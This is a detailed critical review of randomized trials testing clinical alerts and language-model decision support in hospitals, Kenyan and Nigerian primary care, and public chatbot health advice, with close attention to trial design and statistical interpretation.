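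The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Across all six hospitals, the alert led doctors to order fluids for about 4 more patients in 100. If doctors at the two non-teaching hospitals responded similarly, then even if every extra order had led to a death, the orders would account for only about 4 of the 7 extra deaths per 100 patients there.

Suppose that, before the trial, a reader was 95% sure that such an alert would raise or lower the risk of death by no more than about a third. Combining that belief with the adjusted result gives a relative risk of about 1.19, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.50, and a probability of about 93% that the alert did some harm in these hospitals. A reader who was more sceptical at the outset would arrive at a lower probability of harm. It is reasonable to think that the alert did harm, but probably much less than the raw numbers suggest.

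Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating" but also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which goes further than the evidence.

Researchers can limit false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each test. With six tests, a threshold of 0.05/6, or about 0.008, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%. But the trial will then miss more real harms, which may be the worse mistake when patients could die. For safety, it makes more sense to take weak signals seriously and then test them in a new trial. A trial of about 1,200 patients in non-teaching hospitals would have an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.58. The same chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.2 would require about 9,000 patients.

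### When the same doctor treats both arms

Randomizing individual patients made the comparison within each hospital unusually clean, because patients in both arms had the same doctors, on the same wards, in the same months. The trial did not have to estimate a pandemic's effect on the death rate, as the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts did. The usual objection to this design is that alerts about some patients may change how doctors treat the others. Randomizing doctors would not have prevented this, because a median of seven clinicians received alerts about each patient, and many of a patient's clinicians changed during the stay.

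The researchers enlarged the sample by 20% to allow for contamination. That compensates for a loss of about 9% of the effect but does not correct the estimate. If doctors had been gradually learning from the alert, its effect should have shrunk over time, but the researchers found no sign of this.

Contamination can hide harm as well as benefit. If a doctor has ten patients, five of them in the alert arm, and the pop-ups take time away from all ten, care gets worse in both arms and the trial finds no difference. A trial that randomizes patients can detect harm only if it falls more heavily on the patients whose records show the alert. Distraction could therefore explain the excess deaths only if it drew attention away from those patients' other problems. To measure harm to the other patients on the ward, researchers would have to randomize whole wards or hospitals.

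### More specific alerts and advice

The alert identified a problem without offering a solution, so the same group next tested a more specific one. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury at four teaching hospitals. All were taking at least one drug that might worsen the injury: an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a RAAS inhibitor or a proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid. The new alert listed the drugs and linked to the screen for stopping them.

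Doctors stopped at least one of these drugs within a day for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% of those without it. The main outcome, again worsening injury, dialysis or death, occurred in 23.1% of patients with the alert and 25.3% of those without it (relative risk 0.92, interval 0.83 to 1.01). Fewer patients died with the alert (10.0%) than without it (11.2%), but the interval around the relative risk of 0.90 included 1, meaning no difference (0.77 to 1.06).

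Patients taking proton pump inhibitors did seem to benefit (relative risk 0.88, interval 0.79 to 0.98), and the researchers suggest that the alert may help this group. This result deserves the same suspicion as the deaths in the earlier trial, because these patients were one of three drug groups and the researchers estimated that only about 11% of the benefit came from stopping the drug. The alert's effect also varied among the four hospitals (p = 0.03), although all were teaching hospitals.

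The group then replaced the automated message with advice from human experts. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Aklilu, Menez and colleagues had a physician and a pharmacist write advice for each of 4,003 patients within an hour of detection. Patients were randomized after the advice was written, and only doctors in one arm received it. The control arm therefore shows how much of the advice doctors would have carried out anyway, which was 24.3%, compared with 33.8% among doctors who received it. The difference is about one additional step for every three patients, and it did not improve their health. The main outcome occurred in 19.8% of patients with the advice and 18.4% without it, a difference of 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.1 to 3.8).

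Other groups have had similar results. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,208 patients in Nanjing. Combining an alert with a set of recommended treatments changed their care but not their outcomes. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths.

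Predicting the injury before it happens has not helped so far either. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learned risk score to select 180 patients, half of whom received an early visit from a kidney specialist. The visits did not protect patients' kidneys. Eight patients died in hospital with the early visit and six without it, a result consistent with the visits halving the risk of death or more than tripling it. A trial this small provides almost no evidence about safety, and uplift studies can have the same problem when they try to rule out harm.

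### A machine-learned warning with fewer deaths

A much larger trial of machine learning, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, had a better result. It tested CONCERN, which estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating. Nurses check more often on patients they are worried about, and CONCERN converts the timing and frequency of those checks into an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The whole care team can see the score.

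The trial randomized 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the system and 0.95% on units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Randomized evidence of lower mortality is uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes randomized sepsis trials that mainly showed faster antibiotics, while the effects on mortality came from studies without randomization.

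CONCERN may have worked better than the kidney alert because it gave doctors new information. The creatinine result was in the patient's record anyway, and by the time creatinine rose, the kidneys were already injured. Doctors may never hear about a nurse's growing worry, which can come early enough for them to prevent a crisis.

A 42% reduction in deaths is very large for a risk score, and because the trial randomized units, the result is less certain than if the same number of patients had been randomized individually. If the two arms were equal in size, an intracluster correlation of only about 0.009 would make the raw difference compatible with no effect. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how well the analysis accounted for differences between units. The trial also could not have detected harm confined to a few units, because the average unit had only about six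 deaths.

### How a safety board watches for harm

Researchers usually avoid looking at results by arm while a trial is running, because knowing them could influence how they run it. Instead, a committee of independent experts, called a data and safety monitoring board, reviews the accumulating results at set times and can recommend stopping the trial.

The board needs strict thresholds because each check of the data is another chance of a false alarm. Testing at the 5% level halfway through a trial and again at the end raises the false-alarm rate to about 8%. In the six-hospital trial, the guidelines called for stopping if the interim p-value was 0.001 or lower for benefit, or 0.005 or lower for harm. The trial could therefore stop for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to stop for benefit.

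The board reviewed that trial four times and did not detect the problem. Its one formal interim analysis took place before the two non-teaching hospitals had enrolled anyone, and the board never examined the hospitals separately. Even with separate figures, it might not have stopped the trial. If the death rates at those two hospitals had been the same halfway through enrolment as at the end, the p-value would have been about 0.04. That is well above the stopping threshold of 0.005, but it would have given the board a reason to look again soon.

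Wilson's group planned to start the next trial in teaching hospitals and have an outside board check for harm halfway through. Only then would the trial expand to the non-teaching hospitals, where the board would make a separate check. Wilson and colleagues report that the interim results showed no harm, but the ethics board still refused the expansion. The trial therefore never tested the new alert in the hospitals where the old one had seemed dangerous. Before that trial finished, Wilson had written in BMJ that it would be strange if hospitals could use such alerts without real oversight while researchers could not study them rigorously.

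## A language model checking clinicians' notes in primary care

The kidney alert could warn doctors about only one condition, but a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can comment on anything a clinician writes down. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used one since 2024 to check its clinicians' notes for mistakes. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and treat everything from coughs to chest pain, often with no doctor to consult. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, language models gave more accurate and safer answers than clinicians on written cases from Kenya.

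Clinicians using the original version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in about 60% of visits. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from that period. The model gave harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those the advice ended up in the clinician's final notes. But in 118 visits, clinicians who used the tool completely removed a risk from their original notes. Penda's own staff had earlier checked about 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, fewer than one in 1,000 such checks would find none by chance, so the staff probably applied a more lenient standard.

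The second version runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up with advice that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can still reject.

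### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without it. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. For visits in March and April, the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18%) among clinicians with the tool. That is one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

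These figures imply that the graders found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it. But Penda phoned patients about a week after their visit, and 39% answered. Of those, only 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better (p = 0.23). Most of what the graders called errors evidently made no difference to how patients felt a week later.

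The grading had two weaknesses, which could bias the results in opposite directions. Pairs of physicians who graded the same visit agreed only slightly more often than chance about whether it contained a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such random disagreement makes a real improvement look smaller. But the graders saw only what clinicians had written, so a clinician who asked the right questions without recording them all could be marked down, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the biggest improvement, a 32% fall in history-taking errors, may therefore have been an improvement in note-taking.

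Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the notes. One of them, GPT-4.1, found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, a larger reduction than the physicians found. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because clinicians using the tool had already revised their notes to address problems a language model had flagged.

### Persuading clinicians to act on the alerts

In February, during a trial period for clinicians to get used to the tool, it had little effect. Clinicians finished 35 to 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, whether or not they could see the alerts. The software also generated alerts for clinicians without the tool but hid them, so the researchers could compare the two groups. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval included no change.

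In March, Penda began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others in using it. Each clinician with the tool also received their rate of unresolved red alerts and their rank among peers, similar to the weekly comparisons that oncologists in Pennsylvania received. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

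The coaching may well have made the difference, but the study cannot prove it, because every clinician with the tool was coached. Penda had also spent February improving the instructions to the model and fixing delays that made alerts arrive too late. The change in effect is not statistically clear either. Based on the published intervals, the p-value for the difference between the two periods is about 0.07 for treatment errors and 0.18 for diagnostic errors. Penda could have tested the coaching by giving it to a random half of the clinicians who had the tool.

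Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but did not fall in the other group. One clinician reported that the tool also influenced colleagues who didn't have it, which would contaminate the comparison between the groups.

### The trial that followed patients

The main outcome in the next study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was patients' health, measured as treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription. The study randomized 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, 52 to have AI Consult and 51 to work without it. It enrolled patients between April and July 2025,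 and research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failure, without knowing whether the patient's clinician had AI Consult.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

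The same panel graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes written with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness. None of the three intervals included zero difference.

The trial found no such improvement in specific actions. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.67 to 1.08). Officers with the tool were also no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, or to recognize malnutrition in young children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients and could have missed a real improvement. But the high blood pressure result was based on 5,582 adults, so any improvement there was probably small at most.

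The trial's conditions probably weakened the tool's effect. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use it, whereas Penda had coached and ranked clinicians during the rollout. The trial also began four days after the rollout ended. Unless clinicians stayed in the same groups as in the rollout, many control officers had been using the tool until the week before and may have kept some habits they learned from it.

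The choice of outcome may have hidden some benefits too. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described one case in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. A baby seemed to have a cold, but a yellow alert led Njeri to listen to the baby's heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the baby would have gone home and might well have counted as a treatment success two weeks later.

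A correct decision can look like a failure. In the rollout study, 7.9% of patients who had received unsuitable medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only suitable ones. This comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that some patients are dissatisfied when a clinician rightly refuses them an antibiotic. If they come back because they still have a cough, researchers may count the visit as a treatment failure.

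### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw figures give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly in favour of working without the tool, while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the tool, so readers could easily get opposite impressions of the trial. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%, while NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both report that the difference was not statistically significant.

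The disagreement may have arisen because the two arms drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw an officer without it and 1,088 saw one with it. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to have a treatment failure for reasons unrelated to the tool, the tool would look worse than it should.

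The next table illustrates this with two invented clinics. In both of them, the tool prevents a fifth of treatment failures.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| High-risk clinic | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 84 of 3,500 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 96 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because 70% of the patients in that arm are at the high-risk clinic. If each arm had half of its patients at each clinic, the rates would be 2.0% without the tool and 1.6% with it. Adjusting for clinic recovers this comparison.

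Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy in their trial, so the example shows only what could have happened. The clinics would have to differ a lot to explain all of it. For 1.08 to become 0.77, the patients in the tool's arm must have had about 40% higher odds of failure to begin with. That would happen if, for instance, compared with most clinics, failures were three times as common at Zimmerman and 60% less common at Pipeline and Umoja 1 (another clinic with mostly control patients).

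Differences between officers could also contribute. In the raw rates, an officer with 300 patients counts ten times as much as one with 30. The adjusted model gives them more similar weights, because it treats patients of the same officer as partly repeating the same information. One busy officer with many failures could therefore raise the raw rate in the tool's arm much more than the adjusted rate.

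The adjusted estimate is the better one, because the trial randomized officers and there were too few of them for chance to balance the groups across 16 clinics. But it depends on a statistical model, so it is less secure than an estimate from a balanced trial. The researchers report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so most clinics would be expected to agree with it. There were only about 12 failures per clinic, and one clinic had 24 control patients. Randomizing officers separately within each clinic, as Penda had done in the rollout, would have made the result depend less on the adjustment.

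### A trial designed to detect a halving of failures

The researchers planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The standard formula for the number of patients in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.01, it gives about 2,300 patients per arm, or 4,600 in total. The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 for the clustering of patients by officer, which raises the total to 6,900. Allowing for the loss of 10% of patients raises it to about 7,700, so their target of 9,000 left some margin.

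They planned for about 90 patients per officer, so a design effect of 1.5 implies an intracluster correlation of 0.5/89, or about 0.006. Their guess was close, since the published interval is as wide as one would expect from a design effect of about 1.4.

The control arm's treatment failure rate was 2.0%, the rate Agweyu and colleagues had planned for, although they write that failures were less common than they had anticipated. The problem was that they had designed the trial to detect a very large effect. In the rollout study, the tool had reduced treatment errors by 13%. Even if every treatment failure resulted from such an error, and all errors were equally dangerous, a 13% reduction would lower the failure rate only from 2% to 1.74%.

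The table shows what a trial would need to have an 80% chance of detecting smaller effects. It does not allow for patients lost to follow-up.

| Effect to detect | Failures or events needed | Patients, ignoring clustering | Patients, with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 70 | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | 380 | 22,000 | 32,000 |
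| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.74% | 1,600 | 85,000 | 128,000 |
| Death or hospitalization falls from 0.4% to 0.3% | 380 | 109,000 | 164,000 |

The precision of a trial of a rare outcome depends on the number of events, not the number of patients. Detecting a reduction of a quarter takes about 380 events whether the outcome is common or rare. If only 3 or 4 patients in 1,000 die or go to hospital, researchers must enrol more than 100,000 patients to see that many events. This trial had 31 events, and Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

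The researchers considered extending the trial to measure deaths and hospitalizations but decided against it. Following the same 103 officers for longer would not have been enough, because with an intracluster correlation of 0.006, the effective sample cannot exceed about 18,000 patients, however many each officer treats. The correlation may be lower for deaths and hospitalizations than for treatment failures, but a trial large enough to measure them would still need many more clinics than Penda has.

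A small benefit could still be worth paying for. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. The language model costs about $0.04 per patient, so if the estimate is right, preventing one failure costs about $8, plus the cost of software and training. The officers' antibiotic prescriptions also cost $0.15 less per patient with the tool, though the researchers did not decide to examine costs until after the trial. On this evidence, a clinic that already has the software could reasonably keep using it if it does no harm.

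The evidence on harm does not fully support the article's description of the tool as safe. Fourteen patients died or went to hospital in the group whose clinicians had the tool, and 17 did in the group without it. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But the interval around the odds ratio of 0.77 runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial could not rule out that the tool nearly doubled the odds of such an event.

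### What happened to 1,000 red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts that officers saw during the trial. For each alert, it judged the advice, whether the officer followed it, and whether that decision was justified.

| | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| **Quality of the advice** | |
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
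| **What the officer did** | |
| Followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |
| **The officer's decision** | |
| Justified | 284 |
| Not justified | 716 |

The advice was usually good, but officers rarely followed all of it. They fully followed 195 alerts. Even if all of those were good, officers followed at least 723 other good alerts only partly or not at all. The panel found 716 decisions unjustified. Officers completely rejected the advice only 232 times, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions they had followed some or all of it. In most of these, the officer probably did only part of what a good alert recommended, such as correcting the diagnosis but keeping an unnecessary drug.

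A better model could not improve this step much, since 92% of the red alerts were already good. More of the benefit was lost afterwards, when officers decided what to do. A newer model might still help by explaining its advice more convincingly or by catching errors that GPT-4o missed. A review of red alerts cannot show how many errors the model missed, but the rollout study gives some indication. In visits where the last signal about treatment was green, physicians found a treatment error 34% of the time. Either the model missed many errors, or the physicians had stricter standards than the tool was designed to enforce.

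### Patients left out after randomization

The trial's main analysis is not a strict intention-to-treat analysis, although the article calls it one. Of 10,591 eligible patients who agreed to take part, it includes 9,347. The other 1,244 dropped out of the analysis for these reasons:

| Reason | Patients |
|---|---|
| The officer had not agreed to join the trial | 570 |
| Officers from both arms saw the patient | 306 |
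| Several officers from the same arm saw the patient | 254 |
| The patient withdrew or could not be reached | 101 |
| The visit could not be linked to a medical record | 13 |

Excluding the 570 patients of officers who had not joined is harmless, because those officers were never part of the comparison. Excluding the 560 patients who saw several officers is more of a concern. According to the methods section, patients treated by officers from the other arm stayed in the intention-to-treat analysis, but the flow diagram shows that the researchers removed them. Some saw a second officer because of a shift change, and others because they came back for a follow-up review. If any came back because they were still ill, the analysis left out some of the treatment failures it was meant to count.

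There is no sign that this favoured one arm. Among patients who saw several officers from the same arm, the researchers excluded 130 with the tool and 124 without it. But they lost 61 patients to follow-up in the tool's arm and only 29 in the control arm. These losses are small relative to the size of the arms, but not to the roughly 100 treatment failures in each. If a fifth of these patients had a treatment failure, the tool's arm would gain about 12 failures and the control arm about 6.

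A software error also briefly gave some control officers access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits, or about 1% of the control arm's patients. Even if the tool worked perfectly in all of those visits, the error would have diluted its measured effect by only about 1%.

### Comparing two plans for the same patient

If physicians graded the notes as better but patients' health showed no clear change, the trial may have been too small to detect one, or the physicians may have seen improvements that weren't there. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of grading at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

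The study involved 21 community health workers and 660 patients. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan covering the diagnosis, tests and treatment. A language model then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. The registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), identifies the model as OpenAI's o1-mini. Neither the original plan nor the revised one affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently, provided the treatment, and later rated both plans without being told which was which.

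This design compares two plans for the same patient, so differences between patients cannot distort the result. It also needs far fewer patients. For the share of plans with an error, the published standard error is about half what separate groups of the same size would give, so separate groups would have needed about four times as many patients for the same precision.

The design also cannot measure health outcomes, because no patient received care based on the model's advice. It also has no comparison group of health workers who revised their plans without the model, so some of the improvements may have come from looking at the plan a second time rather than from the model's advice.

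Only the order in which physicians saw the two plans was random. For the first few weeks, a software error always showed them the original plan first. Physicians tended to judge the first plan more harshly, which would have favoured the model, so Abaluck and colleagues excluded those patients from the analysis of physicians' ratings. That left 491 patients, about 450 of whom had usable ratings.

After reading the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. In 95% of visits they said that the model had helped them provide better care, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the share was 0.9 percentage points lower with the model's help (interval for the change about −4.0 to 2.2). Slightly fewer of the revised plans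 left out a needed drug or instruction, but they also included more tests of little use. The model may have prevented some of the most dangerous plans, since the share that risked lasting harm fell from 8.6% to 7.7%, but this could be chance.

### When the graders have not met the patient

Three academic physicians, who had more training than the physicians at the clinics, also graded the plans for 59 of the patients. Like the graders in Kenya, they worked only from records. The two groups of physicians reached different conclusions about the same plans.

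| Ratings of the same 59 patients | Academic physicians, from records | Clinic physicians, who had examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change with the model's help, in points | −16 | −4 |
| Original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The academic physicians clearly preferred the revised plans, while the clinic physicians had no clear preference. The two groups' estimates of how many errors the model removed differed by 12 points, but this could be chance, since the interval around the difference just includes zero. Their disagreement about which plan was less harmful is harder to attribute to chance (p is about 0.02).

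These 59 patients were not typical, because Abaluck and colleagues chose cases where a clinic physician had considered the original plan very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. Some of the especially bad ratings of the original plan would have been flukes, so selecting patients by those ratings should, if anything, make the revised plan look better to the clinic physicians. They still saw no clear improvement.

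Missing information cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the academic physicians also had the clinic physician's notes and all the test results. Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model often prompted health workers to do more. The academic physicians gave more credit for this than the clinic physicians did. They may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. A study that followed patients' blood pressure for a year could show who was right.

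The researchers also used laboratory tests, whose results did not depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. They offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the health worker had ordered them. The model's advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative. They also dropped one that would have been positive, after a health worker misapplied correct advice. But they added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. The health workers missed about as many cases as before, and the share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions hardly changed.

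Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the model was poor at identifying who had anaemia, because one of the 27 added tests (3.7%) was positive, compared with 10.9% when they screened patients broadly. This is weak evidence, since 27 screened patients chosen at random would include one case or none about 19% of the time. The laboratory results are better evidence of the overall lack of improvement than of the model's accuracy.

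The researchers also used another language model, GPT-5, to compare each piece of advice with what the clinic physician had decided. The advising model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the changes in the first group and 34% of those in the second, so they barely filtered out the advice that the physician would have rejected. Giving the advising model the physician's description of the patient improved its advice about tests a little, which suggests that incomplete notes were only part of the problem.

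The higher grades in Kenya are good evidence that AI Consult improved what clinicians wrote, but weaker evidence that it improved their care. The Nigerian study shows that physicians grading from records can see a clear improvement where physicians who met the patients do not. It does not show that the better grades in Kenya were an illusion. AI Consult used a different model with instructions that Penda had refined for months, and it interrupted clinicians only for serious concerns, whereas the Nigerian model commented on every plan. The Kenyan panel also judged nearly all of the red alerts it reviewed to be good advice.

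A trial like the one in Kenya could measure the difference by having a physician re-examine a few hundred randomly chosen patients from each arm on the day of their visit. The physician would not need to know which officers had the tool, and could judge each officer's plan against the patient's actual condition instead of the notes. This would take far fewer patients than a trial measuring deaths and hospitalizations.

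## Chatbot advice to the public on health and personal problems

The clinicians who used AI Consult could check its advice against their training, and the consequences fell on their patients. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache at home usually lacks such training and bears the consequences themselves.

### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3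 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and was more likely to name a relevant condition (odds ratio 1.76, 95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

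Choosing the right response matters more than naming the condition, because someone who calls an ambulance for the wrong reason still gets to hospital. The models' own advice on how to respond was part of the problem. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time, and copying the model's answer every time would have raised that by only about 13 percentage points. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, such as a gain of three or four points.

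Participants were paid £2.25 to work through written scenarios and were not ill themselves, so this was not a field trial. People with real symptoms might describe them more carefully, or might panic. They would also have to notice the symptoms themselves, whereas participants had all the relevant facts on screen.

### Where the conversations lost information

| | Share with a relevant condition |
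|---|---|
| The model names one when given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | about 69% |
| The participant names one in the final answer | less than 34.5% |

The models' accuracy fell between the first two rows partly because people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message described the symptoms incompletely, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

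The larger loss came afterwards, when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. Similarly, the health workers in Nigeria followed good and bad suggestions at nearly the same rate.

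Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. For some conditions, models scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions, while people using them scored below 20% in the experiment. The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

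The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o it used. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who described the newer models as significantly better at health questions. Tests on written cases in early 2026 were less encouraging. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 models on 45 cases. The best model chose the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, a version made for patients, failed to recommend the emergency room in 52% of the cases where clinicians thought it necessary. OpenAI and its competitors have released stronger models since these tests.

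More medical knowledge would not by itself recover facts that the user never typed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that standard tests miss this problem because they use tidy cases that somebody has already prepared from the patient's worries. A model that asks for the missing facts might help, as might teaching people how to use it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave a random half of 2,113 people in China short video lessons on talking to a medical chatbot. Judged by their conversations, those who had the lessons understood their health needs better (2.95 versus 2.34 on a five-point scale). The trial did not measure whether they made better decisions.

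### Advice on people's own problems

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a field trial, because participants discussed their own problems and could act on the advice. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Participants chose to answer questions about their health, career or relationships, and were randomly assigned to one of nine arms. In eight arms, they discussed the problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. These arms covered every combination of three features: extra safety instructions, instructions to give actionable advice, and access to the participant's personal information. In the control arm, participants talked to the chatbot about their hobbies or interests.

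About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later. In the eight advice arms, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control arm, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. Among the advice arms, only access to personal information made a clear difference, raising the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

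Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, more than 60% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that users don't adjust their trust to the risk. But the researchers did not randomize the stakes, and most participants brought fairly minor problems.

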